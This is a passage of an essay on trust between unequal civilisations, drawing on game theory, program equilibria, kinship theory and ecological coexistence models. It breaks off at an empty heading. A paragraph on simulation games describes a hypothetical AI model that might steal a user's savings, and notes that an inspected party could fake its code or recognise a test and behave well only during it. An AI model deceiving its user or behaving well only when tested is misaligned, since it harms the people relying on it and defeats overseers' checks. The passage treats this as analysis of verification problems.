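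In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie replies to Lewis by imagining a perfectly symmetrical universe in which an exact double mirrors everything he does. If he kills a bird with a stone, the double kills one too. Leslie doesn't cause the second death, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone, and he calls this "quasi-causation". He thinks Lewis's argument wrongly treats the two choices as disconnected. If you had watched a replica copy your every movement for hours, he thinks, you would hardly bet on it suddenly doing the opposite. Even a replica that copied you 92% of the time would give you good reason to cooperate.

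A causal decision theorist can agree that people who cooperate with their replicas end up richer than people who defect, and still hold that each cooperator would have been even richer by defecting. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Christoph Schmidt-Petri (2004) sides with the causal theorists about a single game, but with their opponents when the game repeats indefinitely. First contact across hundreds of light years would be much closer to a single game.

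A civilisation deciding whether to rely on its neighbour should care more about which decision theory the neighbour follows than about which theory is correct. Two followers of Lewis would reason in exactly the same way, and both would defect. Similarity leads to cooperation only if both sides treat it as a reason to cooperate.

Hofstadter's own experiment suggests that this degree of similarity is hard to reach even among people from the same country and social circle. He invited twenty friends, whom he described as about equally bright, to play one round against each of the others for payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15, when everyone could have had $57. Two friends picked at random would have made the same choice about 56% of the time, well below the 71% above which cooperating pays more, and they matched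 that often mainly because most of them defected.

Similar minds can also share their doubts. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody pushes a button, but if anyone pushes it, those who push get $100 and the rest get nothing. Pushing has the higher expected payoff if each of the others is less than about 89% likely to refrain. A player who feels a slight doubt will realise that the others probably feel it too, which is a reason for more doubt. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever players would succumb to it faster. It resembles Liu's chain of suspicion, except that it arises because the players think alike.

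A power gap causes a further difficulty, because Hofstadter's argument relies on each player seeing that the other faces exactly the same problem. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational reasoning to unequal games, but the players must still apply the same logic to the same shared assumptions. A strong civilisation and a weak one may not even agree on what each stands to lose.

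### Whether to send a message at all

A message of similarity is no use unless somebody sends it. De Vladar (2012), in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, offers an explanation of why nobody may have done so. Listening for signals is cheap and transmitting costs more, so every civilisation would rather let the others transmit. If *c* is the extra cost, the payoffs to us are:

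| | They transmit | They only listen |
|---|---|---|
| We transmit | 1 | −*c* |
| We only listen | 1 + *c* | 0 |

Each civilisation does better by listening than by transmitting, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its outcome is a galaxy where everyone listens and no one transmits. Fischer's threshold for this game is (1 + 2*c*) / (2 + 2*c*). If *c* is 1, a civilisation should transmit once it is more than 75% sure that others will make the same choice.

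Silence is easier to break if a real conversation is worth much more than overhearing a signal. If mutual transmission is worth 5 instead of 1, and *c* is still 1, transmitting is the better choice when more than a quarter of the others transmit.

De Vladar then adds hostile civilisations, which impose a large cost, *e*, on anyone who transmits to them while they stay silent. Since nobody knows how many civilisations are hostile or how many transmit, he averages over all the possibilities. He recommends transmitting to a fraction of the stars we search, roughly 2(*c* + 1)/*e*. This fraction shrinks as the danger grows, but danger alone never reduces it to zero.

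His result depends heavily on the value of *e*. He sets it at about ten trillion dollars, ten times a common estimate of the cost of the Iraq war, and concludes that we should message between one star in 100,000 and one in 10,000. If being conquered were a thousand times worse, the fraction would be a thousand times smaller. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, reports the opposite advice, to stay silent, for much the same reasons Liu gives for hiding. People have sent only a few deliberate messages since the first, to Venus, in 1962.

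Strangely, under de Vladar's rule we should also send nothing if the rewards of communication rise above a sixth of *e*. This is because he chooses how often to transmit so that our average payoff is the same whether or not conditions favour transmitting, instead of choosing the rate with the highest payoff overall. That is a way of hedging, but it is hard to see why a civilisation should hedge by talking less as talking becomes more valuable. He also assumes that both sides face the same costs and rewards, though he admits that any civilisation we hear from is likely to be much older than ours.

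### Minds that can't hide their thoughts

Neither side would need these estimates if it could see what the other was thinking. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant imagined rational beings on another planet who could think only aloud, whether awake or asleep, alone or in company. He couldn't see how they would live in peace or respect each other unless they were "all as pure as angels", even though it seems that beings who can't deceive would have no trouble trusting one another.

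Cohen (2008), in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, explains that people constantly have thoughts that would insult or alarm their neighbours, and get along partly by keeping quiet about them. Politeness is a pretence, but it deceives nobody because everyone recognises it as one. Cohen adds that beings used to hearing each other's every thought might develop different manners and take less offence, whereas Kant's argument assumes that they are like us in every other way.

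Openness between civilisations would help most in an assurance game, where two peaceful sides lack only the knowledge that both are peaceful. It helps less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a civilisation that learns its neighbour has resolved to cooperate can get the highest payoff by exploiting it. To be safe, the neighbour must resolve to cooperate only with those who will cooperate in return.

### Players who can read each other

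Computer scientists have made this idea precise. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 4, mutual defection 2 and exploitation 5, so two CliqueBots get 4 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot will meet defection and get at most 2. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, without goodwill or later punishment. It also doesn't depend on Hofstadter's view of rationality,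 because changing your program causes the other program to act differently. But CliqueBot defects against a program that differs by even one character, so it would be useless to civilisations that developed separately.

Another program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of it, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists.

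A third program needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops after about twenty steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the one before it does too, and so on back to the start. A program that always defects gets only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2, or 2.15, against it. This method works even on a program whose reasoning is hard to interpret, which makes it the most promising of the three for alien minds. But with three players, each simulation would start 1.9 more on average, and the process might never end.

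Players may be able to cooperate without reading everything about each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program sees only a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ, and cooperates if it is below a threshold its designer has chosen. In one example, mutual cooperation is worth 3 and both designers choose a threshold of 1, so both programs always cooperate. If one designer lowers hers to 0.9, the programs become less alike. Her program now defects 20% of the time, but the other defects 10% of the time in response, and her average payoff falls to 2.9. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, find a similar result for players that adjust their behaviour gradually. Once each player's behaviour depends strongly enough on the other's inner settings, selfish learning leads towards cooperation instead of defection.

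The number has to be credible, however, and Fischer and Avrashi's pictures lack that credibility. The number could be credible if a trusted mediator supplied it, or if the two sides knew that the same source had produced both programs. Cooperation also doesn't arise easily by trial and error. When the experimenters trained pairs of neural networks against each other, all 26 pairs ended up at mutual defection or close to it. When each network had first learned to cooperate with copies of itself, the pairs reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs.

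Readable programs don't guarantee a fair bargain. In the game with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the two sides could choose programs that make the weaker always cooperate and the stronger defect 40% of the time. The stronger then averages 4.4 and the weaker 2.4. If either deviates, the other defects and neither can get more than 2, so the weaker side has no reason to refuse. Many such bargains are stable, and a stronger civilisation would probably have more say over which one they adopted.

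### When only one side can read the other

A program equilibrium works only if each side can read the other. If two civilisations are very unequal, the stronger could perhaps simulate the weaker in detail, but the weaker might be unable to understand the stronger.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one side can check the other, at a cost. In their main example, Alice must decide whether to let a company's AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. An honest assistant would earn $25,000 each for her and the company, but a dishonest one would take everything. Without a way to check, she refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to test the assistant, there is a stable outcome in which she tests it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and the company cheats only 7% of the time. She then gains $16,250 on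 average and the company $25,000. There is also a second stable outcome, in which the company usually cheats and she refuses.

Checking works here because the party that could lose everything can inspect the party it has to trust. A weaker civilisation would need to inspect the stronger one. Kovařík and colleagues note that the inspected party might hand over fake code, change the code afterwards, or recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. A power gap makes each of these easier for the stronger side to do and harder for the weaker side to detect.

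Suppose the weaker side thinks the stronger is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and a peaceful civilisation always passes the test. If a hostile one could fake a pass 80% of the time, a pass would raise the weaker side's confidence that the stronger is peaceful from 50% to only 56%. To exceed the two-thirds that the original assurance game requires, the test must catch more than half of hostile civilisations. The weaker side would have trouble estimating how many it would catch, since it has no other superior civilisations to try the test on.

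It is easier for a stronger civilisation to inspect a weaker one than the reverse, and this sometimes helps both. In Kuusela and Roy's simulation, a strong civilisation with scruples sometimes attacked because it didn't know whether its weaker neighbour had any. If it could read the neighbour's mind, it might find that it had nothing to fear.

But being readable can also take away the weaker side's protection. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners whose joint business would earn them 100 each. One of them guards the money with a password. If the other can simulate her well enough to learn the password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and never agrees to the partnership, so both miss out on the 100. A weak civilisation's hiding places and plans for retaliation are like the password.

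## Shared descent: sibling worlds and humanity's own colonies

Civilisations that can't read each other's minds might still expect to be alike in some ways if they have a common ancestor. They might also hope for goodwill that doesn't depend on a bargain, since parents look after their children without one. The common ancestor could be as remote as a microbe that seeded two planets, or as recent as the society a colony left a few centuries ago.

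### Siblings from the Sun's birth cluster

Robin Hanson, the economist who preferred law to shared values, imagined aliens distantly related to humans in *UFOs*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wanted to show that alien visits to Earth would be compatible with known science, not to claim that any had happened. His scenario is useful here as a thought experiment.

Life begins on a planet he calls Eden, through an event that happens about once in a million galaxies. An impact throws a rock carrying microbes into space, and it eventually reaches the crowded cluster where the Sun and thousands of other stars are forming. Other rocks spread the microbes from planet to planet within the cluster. The stars then drift apart, and life evolves separately around each of them for billions of years. One planet produces a civilisation millions of years before Earth does, and its members travel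 to the Sun's sibling stars to see what has become of their relatives.

These elders forbid anyone to remake the galaxy in visible ways, and they want us to obey the rule voluntarily. They are reluctant to kill, enslave or dominate us, so they stay nearby and let us glimpse their abilities, hoping we will come to admire and imitate them. They don't talk to us, because some of their answers would offend us.

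Hanson reviewed the astronomy in a later post, *Panspermia Siblings*. The Sun formed with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 other stars, which took between 135 and 535 million years to separate. In that time, about 30,000 rocks able to protect microbes could have travelled from the Earth to a similar planet around the nearest Sun-like star. For sibling civilisations to exist, intelligence must also be fairly easy to evolve. If life reached 10,000 planets and had to pass three steps on each, with a one-in-ten chance per step, about ten planets would produce civilisations. With six such steps, the expected number falls to 0.01. Hanson concluded that the scenario was less believable than he had first thought.

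In this story, common origin explains how another civilisation could be nearby in an otherwise empty universe. Vinding compares this, in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, to an animal on an isolated planet, which would still have cousins there. Common origin also explains why the elders might have DNA and why their civilisation arose within a few hundred million years of ours.

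But it doesn't explain why they would be reluctant to crush us. Hanson assumes they would be, because otherwise they would have done it already. In another Overcoming Bias post, he attributes their restraint to a moral ideology and supposes they keep weapons in orbit in case we break their rule. On Pettit's account, the elders would therefore dominate us, however much they preferred us to comply willingly.

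### Hamilton's rule

In *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue on the website Centauri Dreams, the science writer Keith Cooper doubts that aliens would treat us as family. He points out that many animals help relatives who carry the same genes, but aliens would not be our relatives unless life had spread between the stars. Life has spread that way in Hanson's scenario, so perhaps the elders would have an evolved reason to be kind to us.

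The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. A gene that causes such help can spread because the relative may carry a copy of it. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a creature that gives up one offspring must enable its sibling to raise more than two extra.

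| Recipient | Relatedness | Benefit needed to outweigh a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | More than 8 |
| Third cousin | 1/128 | More than 128 |
| Tenth cousin | 1/2,097,152 | More than about 2.1 million |

Life on the sibling planets would have separated about four billion years ago, whereas tenth cousins share a pair of ancestors who lived only about 300 years ago.

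It may seem odd that relatedness falls so quickly when any two people have about 99.9% of their DNA in common. The reason is that biologists measure it against the population average. Suppose one creature in five carries a gene for helping, and each creature has a single copy of every gene. A carrier's sibling has a 50% chance of inheriting the same copy, and otherwise has the usual one-in-five chance of carrying the gene, which comes to 0.6 in all. Relatedness is the amount by which this exceeds the average, divided by the most it could exceed it:

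*r* = (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

A stranger has only the average chance of carrying the gene, 0.2, so the same calculation gives zero. If everyone carries a gene, helping one carrier rather than another doesn't make the gene more common.

After four billion years apart, life on sibling planets would share little except genes that every organism carries, such as those for basic cell chemistry. A gene for helping others would have arisen long after the lineages separated, so we could not have inherited the elders' version. Under Hamilton's rule, they would therefore have almost no reason to make sacrifices for us.

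Sibling civilisations would meet far too rarely for a habit of helping each other to evolve, because selection can only shape a habit that affects reproduction over many generations. This would be true even if we measured relatedness against all the life in the universe, which would make life on sibling planets seem closely related.

Even close relatives can be dangerous. When a Nazca booby, a Pacific seabird, hatches two chicks, the elder nearly always pushes the younger out of the nest to die. Suppose this raises the elder's chance of survival from 50% to 90%, and the younger would otherwise have had a 60% chance. The elder gains 0.4. The younger loses 0.6, but Hamilton's rule weights a sibling's loss by half, giving 0.3, so selection favours the killing.

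Hamilton's rule concerns what evolves, and creatures often care about others who aren't related to them, as when people adopt children or grieve for their dogs. But such kindness doesn't depend on common descent, so a stranger might receive it too. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, also expects advanced civilisations to leave behind biological reproduction, aggression and favouritism towards kin. If he is right, the elders would be less likely to attack us, but would also have no special feeling for us as relatives.

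### What else relatives might have in common

Descent can pass on ways of thinking as well as genes. But life on the sibling planets diverged when it was all microbial, so neither civilisation could have inherited fear, affection or language from their common ancestor. Humans and octopuses are much more closely related, with a common ancestor that lived more than half a billion years ago, and we still find octopus minds hard to understand. The two civilisations' shared chemistry might even cause trouble, since both could want the same kinds of planet.

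The elders might be curious about us. Vinding argues that knowing how life evolved on Earth would be useful for many different goals, and that an observer who wanted this knowledge might stay out of sight. A sibling planet would be especially useful to study, because it started with the same microbes and turned out differently. The elders would then have a reason to keep us alive and not to interfere. But we would be relying on their interest in the results, which might end once they had learned what they wanted.

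A parent's care would be a better basis for trust, but Hanson's elders neither made nor raised us. A civilisation that had deliberately created another would be more like a parent. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machine minds built by humans would be humanity's descendants even though they carried none of our genes.

In Moravec's case the descendants would become the stronger side, and the parents would need looking after. Natural selection generally favours caring for the young over caring for the old, because the young have their reproductive lives ahead of them. Moravec expected that the machines would eventually seek their own fortunes while humanity faded away. Thinking of the machines as our children wouldn't oblige them to think of us as their parents, so whether they treated us well in the meantime would depend on what their makers had taught them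 to care about.

### One species on many worlds

Humanity's own colonists would start with far more in common than Hanson's siblings, since they would leave with human feelings and the languages and laws of home. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), and the philosopher Émile Torres, in a 2018 paper published under the name Phil Torres, argue that this inheritance would not keep the peace.

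Torres made the argument for general readers in Nautilus. Settlers would adapt to their new worlds through natural selection and, much faster, by altering their own bodies and brains. Their cultures would diverge too. Eventually they might not understand one another's motives, and some might doubt that the others were conscious, which would remove a reason to spare them. Each world would arm itself as a precaution, which could lead to a Hobbesian trap.

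Thomas Hobbes's solution to mutual fear was a common government strong enough to punish attackers. Torres thinks distance rules this out between stars. News of an attack near the star Gliese 581 would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a force travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 80 more to reach the star. Threats of retaliation might also fail, because a victim with many neighbours might not know which of them had attacked it.

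Deudney also worries about colonies within our own solar system. Byron Williston explains in Boston Review that Earth would be hard to defend because its strong gravity makes it much easier to drop weapons on it than to launch them from it. Deudney's colonists might drop asteroids. In a passage quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a blog review of the book, Deudney adds that humans hesitate to use the deadliest biological weapons partly because the disease could spread to their own side. Once the two sides became different species, a weapon might kill only the enemy. Ćirković replies that many germs infect a wide range of species, so an attacker could not always count on being immune.

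Deudney thinks we should not settle space for at least several centuries, and Torres wants to delay settlement for as long as possible. The philosopher John Danaher goes through Torres's argument step by step in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). He thinks it shows at most that we couldn't rule out a catastrophic war, not how likely one would be.

### Why the colonies might not fight

The distances that prevent a common government also make fighting harder. Deudney compared a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that hydrogen bombs make little difference if the islands are too far apart to deliver them, and that a long journey would give the target time to prepare. Asteroids also make poor weapons, according to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*. An attacker might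 have to divert one decades in advance and steer it very accurately, while the defenders would only have to change its arrival time by a few minutes to make it miss.

The colonies might also have little to fight about. Danaher asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing if the two sides don't need the same resources. Ćirković adds that an interstellar raider would face a defender with far better information and supplies, who could destroy whatever the raider had come to steal. The raider could get the same materials without a battle from any of billions of undefended stars.

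Ćirković makes an exception for a huge gap in technology, but he thinks such a gap is very unlikely between groups of human descent. That seems too confident. A colony that redesigned its own minds might pull far ahead of the others, and Hanson's elders have a lead of millions of years. Ćirković's argument is strongest for colonies of roughly equal power, which need anyone's goodwill less.

History offers some evidence about relations between a parent society and its colonies. Bayesian Investor counts about 11 years of war between Britain and its settler colonies in four centuries, or less than 3% of the time. But those colonies kept close ties with Britain through trade, language and law, and they had only a few centuries in which to diverge. The review also mentions a less comforting precedent. Descendants of the humans who left Africa tens of thousands of years ago eventually became powerful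 enough to dominate people there, and belonging to the same species didn't stop them.

A longer separation ended when modern humans met the Neanderthals, whose ancestors had split from ours roughly half a million years earlier. Williston says we interbred with them for a while and then exterminated them. Ćirković emphasises the interbreeding and doubts the extermination. Either way, kinship didn't preserve the Neanderthals as a separate people, and a weaker civilisation would presumably want to survive as one.

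### Institutions founded before the separation

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford thinks humanity could settle the solar system safely if the colonies belonged to a federation from the start. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), he points out that a signal takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. By comparison, a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, when Americans wrote their federal constitution. New states could join that union as equals, and apart from the Civil War the states have not fought one another. Deudney fears that a government strong enough to control many worlds would become a tyranny. Crawford replies that a federation can divide power between levels of government so that no level has too much.

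This solution works less well between stars, since even the nearest is more than four light years away. Hanson argues that a world government has to be created before self-sufficient colonies are founded around other stars, because nobody could easily impose one afterwards. The elders in his account did so in time and then banned such colonies, which is roughly the policy Deudney recommends. Hanson expects such a government to become rigid and incompetent over millions of years. It might keep the peace among its own people but badly misjudge a younger species.

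Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, is more hopeful. He argues that any civilisation planning its first interstellar colony would realise it was about to lose control. The colonists would spread and adapt to life in space, and their descendants would eventually be stronger than the founding world. Since they couldn't rule these descendants, the founders would look for a form of cooperation that didn't depend on rule.

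Borisenko thinks collective defence would hold this arrangement together, because a few aggressive civilisations will always emerge and worlds that defend one another should outlast worlds that stand alone. Suppose a world has five neighbours, and each has a 30% chance of retaliating against an attacker. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one retaliates is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But they may not decide independently, because retaliation takes a lot of resources and each neighbour might leave it to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

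Foreseeing the danger doesn't guarantee cooperation, either. Founders who expected their colonies to surpass them might stay at home, as Hanson's elders do, or keep the colonies too weak to be a threat. Borisenko also argues that members of the network would have to be strictly honest, because nobody could check what a distant world reported. That makes honesty more valuable, but it also makes lying safer, so the network would need some other way to catch liars, such as comparing reports from several worlds.

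By Borisenko's own figures, contact between related worlds would probably fade. A colony 3.2 light years away could exchange about 25.6 million bits a second with home. But stars move, and after a million years the two might be 160 light years apart, where the same equipment could exchange only about 10,000 bits a second. He expects civilisations to respond by founding new colonies close by. A world would then deal mostly with its current neighbours, whoever they were, and hardly at all with its oldest relatives.

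### Likeness without kinship

A founding world might have two neighbours. One is descended from its own settlers, but after a million years they have different senses and values and no longer reply to messages. The other arose independently and has kept its agreements with the founding world for ten thousand years. The founding world would have much better reason to trust the second neighbour. Shared descent seems to support trust only through the similarities and institutions it leaves behind, and unrelated civilisations could in principle develop both.

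Common descent is still useful at the beginning, when the two sides have no record of dealings. Colonists know that they began with the same languages and moral ideas as the people at home, and a shared origin is harder to fake than a message claiming similarity, so they could reasonably start with a high estimate of strategic similarity. Suppose the estimate starts at 90%, and the part above 50% halves every thousand years. After a thousand years it has fallen to 70%, just below the 71% above which cooperation is the better choice in Fischer's standard prisoner's dilemma. By then, the colonists and the people at home would have had a thousand years to set up treaties and courts and to build a record of keeping their word.

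## Different needs: what competing species show about rivalry over resources

Relatives tend to want the same things. Hanson's sibling civilisations might compete for the same few planets, and a founding world and its colonies would probably use the same metals and fuels. Civilisations with no common ancestor might have less to quarrel over. If one lives in the oceans of cold moons and the other on hot, dry planets, neither gains much by driving the other out. They would then have less to fear from each other, as long as their needs stayed different.

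In the original assurance game, a side had to be more than two-thirds sure that its neighbour would hold back before holding back made sense. Part of the 3 it got for attacking a peaceful neighbour presumably came from what it could take. If the neighbour has nothing the attacker can use, that payoff might fall to 1. Attacking then brings 2 − *p* on average, where *p* is the chance that the neighbour holds back, and holding back brings 4*p*, which is better whenever *p* is above 0.4. A civilisation with no idea what its neighbour would do should therefore leave it alone. Fear can still cause a war, since a side that is nearly sure of being attacked will attack first, but peace now requires much less trust.

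### Darwin's turf and Durkheim's professions

Charles Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that living things can prosper by becoming different from their neighbours, a principle he called divergence of character. He thought the struggle for existence was most severe between members of the same species, which need the same food and face the same dangers, and often severe between closely related species. When a population of meat-eating animals has reached the largest size its country can support, it can grow only if some of its descendants live differently. They might hunt new prey, climb trees, take to the water or eat less meat.

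As evidence, Darwin described a piece of turf, three feet by four, on which he had found twenty species of plants. They belonged to eighteen genera and eight orders, so most were only distantly related.

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim applied the idea to people in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). He wanted to explain why people specialise more as societies grow larger and denser. When more people live close together, those who do the same work take each other's customers, and some have to find other work. Durkheim pointed out that brewers and wine-makers try to supplant each other, while a shoemaker has no quarrel with a hatter. Specialisation lets rivals live side by side instead of fighting until one is defeated.

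Durkheim, however, did not think difference could unite strangers. He held that competition between people who don't already belong to one society only drives them further apart. They move away if there is room, and otherwise grow more different and independent. Before they can depend on each other's work, they need common rules and some moral ties, because contracts require a society to uphold them. On his account, two civilisations that diverged after meeting would probably end up ignoring each other. That may be all a weaker civilisation wants, but it isn't trust in Baier's sense.

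Specialisation doesn't guarantee freedom, either. Durkheim wrote that early tribes killed their defeated enemies, while societies that separated work from war kept them alive as slaves. The slave survived because he did work that the warrior didn't, but the warrior still dominated him.

### The finches of Daphne Major

Peter and Rosemary Grant, biologists at Princeton, saw competition make two species less alike on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of about a third of a square kilometre. They began studying its medium ground finches in 1973. These birds weigh about 18 grams and mostly eat small seeds, but those with the largest beaks can also crack the woody fruit of a plant called *Tribulus* and eat the large seeds inside.

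In late 1982, two female and three male large ground finches settled on the island. Large ground finches weigh about 30 grams and feed mainly on *Tribulus*. *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) reports that medium ground finches take three times as long on average to get a seed out of the fruit. The large ground finches also kept the medium ground finches away from places with fruit.

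The newcomers had only a mild effect at first, because they were few and food was plentiful. By 2003 there were about 350. Then hardly any rain fell for two years, neither species bred, and together they ate most of the *Tribulus* seeds. In the 1970s, Peter Grant had watched eight large ground finches for a few minutes each, and each opened between 9 and 22 segments of the fruit. In 2004 the Grants saw at least 90 birds search for about as long, and none got seeds from more than two segments.

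| | Medium ground finches | Large ground finches |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2004 | 235 | 150 |
| 2005 | 83 | 13 |
| Share lost | 65% | 91% |

The Grants found 68 dead birds, all with empty stomachs. Among the medium ground finches, birds with large beaks, which depended most on the food the newcomers were eating, suffered most in the drought. The next generation's beaks were on average 0.70 standard deviations smaller than those of the parents' generation before the drought. If beak sizes followed a bell curve, the average young bird had a smaller beak than about three-quarters of the older generation. This shift was the strongest evolutionary change in 33 years of study.

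An earlier drought suggests that competition was the cause. Nearly the same amount of rain fell in 1977 as in 2004, but only a handful of large ground finches visited the island. The medium ground finches with large beaks survived best in 1977, because they could eat *Tribulus* seeds when the small seeds ran out.

Genetic evidence fits this account. In a 2016 paper, Lamichhaney and colleagues tested 71 medium ground finches that had survived the drought or died in it. One gene, HMGA2, has a small-beak version and a large-beak version. The small-beak version made up 61% of the copies in the survivors and 37% in the birds that died. The gene explained about 30% of the change in beak size.

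Biologists have few other cases as clear as this one. In an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Grant and Grant 2006*, the Grants said that a review of more than a hundred reported cases had found only six that passed strict tests. The process may be rare, or just hard to document. The Grants also regretted not measuring the seed supply during the drought, though they were confident it had fallen sharply.

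The finches became less alike because the medium ground finches most like their competitors starved. The species survived by giving up most of a food that had saved it in 1977. A civilisation could change its habits without its members dying, but the weaker side would probably still have to do most of the changing. The two species had lived together for more than twenty years before the drought. Similar needs do little harm while there is enough for everyone, so a long peace between two civilisations in good times would be weak evidence of how they would behave in a shortage.

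### How different is different enough

Ecologists describe competition with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

- growth per member of species 1 = *r*₁(1 − α₁₁*N*₁ − α₁₂*N*₂)
- growth per member of species 2 = *r*₂(1 − α₂₁*N*₁ − α₂₂*N*₂)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their growth rates without crowding. The number α₁₁ measures how much each member of species 1 slows the growth of its own species, and α₁₂ measures how much each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1.

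If species 2 lives alone, it grows until it reaches 1/α₂₂ members. If a few members of species 1 then arrive, they are too rare to crowd one another, so their growth rate is *r*₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂), which is positive only if α₁₂ is less than α₂₂. The same reasoning with the species swapped requires α₂₁ to be less than α₁₁. Both conditions hold when each species limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. The two species then coexist, because each can recover whenever it becomes rare.

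The ecologist Peter Chesson restated this condition in terms of how much the species' needs overlap and how unequal the species are as competitors. Johnson and Hastings (2022) give his definitions in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*. Niche overlap, ρ, measures how much the two populations depend on the same resources, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The ratio of their competitive fitness is κ₁/κ₂.

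- ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)
- κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₁α₁₂)

The two species coexist if ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ, where ρ is their niche overlap and κ₁ and κ₂ are their competitive fitnesses. If species 1 is the weaker competitor, only the left-hand inequality matters, so it persists only if niche overlap is smaller than the ratio of its fitness to the stronger species' fitness.

For example, suppose each species' effect on itself is 1. Each member of the stronger species slows the weaker one by 0.8, and each member of the weaker slows the stronger by 0.2. The overlap is √0.16, or 0.4, which is below the fitness ratio of √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5, so the weaker species persists. If their needs become more alike and both effects rise by half, to 1.2 and 0.3, the ratio stays at 0.5 but the overlap rises above it to 0.6, and the weaker species dies out.

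A species can persist without doing well. In the first version of the example, the weaker species settles at only 24% of the numbers it would reach alone, while the stronger keeps 95%. If the stronger side is *F* times as fit, the weaker side keeps a fraction (1 − ρ*F*) / (1 − ρ²) of the numbers it would reach alone. The table uses this formula to show how small the overlap must be for the weaker side to keep nine-tenths of those numbers.

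| How many times as fit the stronger side is | Overlap below which the weaker side survives | Overlap at which it keeps 90% of its numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

A weak civilisation could survive while sharing almost half its needs with a rival twice as fit, but it could share hardly any with a rival a thousand times as fit. Having different needs therefore protects the weaker side least when the gap in fitness is widest, which is also when it has the fewest other defences.

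Competitive fitness, though, measures how hard a population presses on its competitor compared with how hard it presses on itself, not how advanced its technology is. Johnson and Hastings think "competitive advantage" would be a better name. The *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) define a species' basic growth rate as the most it can consume minus what it needs to maintain itself. An advanced civilisation might need an enormous amount. Suppose each of its members gathers 100 units of energy and needs 95, while each member of a simpler civilisation gathers 20 and needs 5. If a shortage reduces what both can gather by a tenth, the advanced civilisation gets 90 per member and begins to shrink, while the simpler one gets 18 and still has 13 to spare. The large ground finches were better at opening *Tribulus*, but they lost a greater share of their population because they had little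 else to eat.

An advanced civilisation might also have few members and not want more, in which case it would compete very little with its neighbours for resources. But it could probably find ways to need less, or take what it lacked by force. A much more powerful civilisation doesn't have to be a much stronger competitor, but it has the means to become one whenever it chooses.

Johnson and Hastings warn that the exact two-species threshold fits only models much like Lotka and Volterra's, and that no simple inequality of this kind works for three or more species. Simha and colleagues (2022) criticise ecologists more broadly for relying on theories of competition despite evidence against those theories' predictions.

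Hutchinson's "paradox of the plankton" is that dozens of species live together in a lake on only a few nutrients. One explanation is that conditions change about as fast as one species can drive out another, so none stays ahead long enough to win. A weak civilisation could hardly rely on this, because a much stronger one might be able to control its own environment.

There is better evidence that having different needs matters than there is for any particular threshold. Chesson, in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), distinguishes equalising mechanisms, which make competitors more evenly matched, from stabilising ones, which make members of a species compete more with each other than with outsiders. Stable coexistence requires some stabilising mechanism, however evenly matched the species are. Buche and colleagues, in *Niche differences not fitness differences explain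 predicted coexistence* (2022), compared several ecological groups and found that different niches were a better explanation than similar fitness for which species could coexist.

### Whether the differences would last

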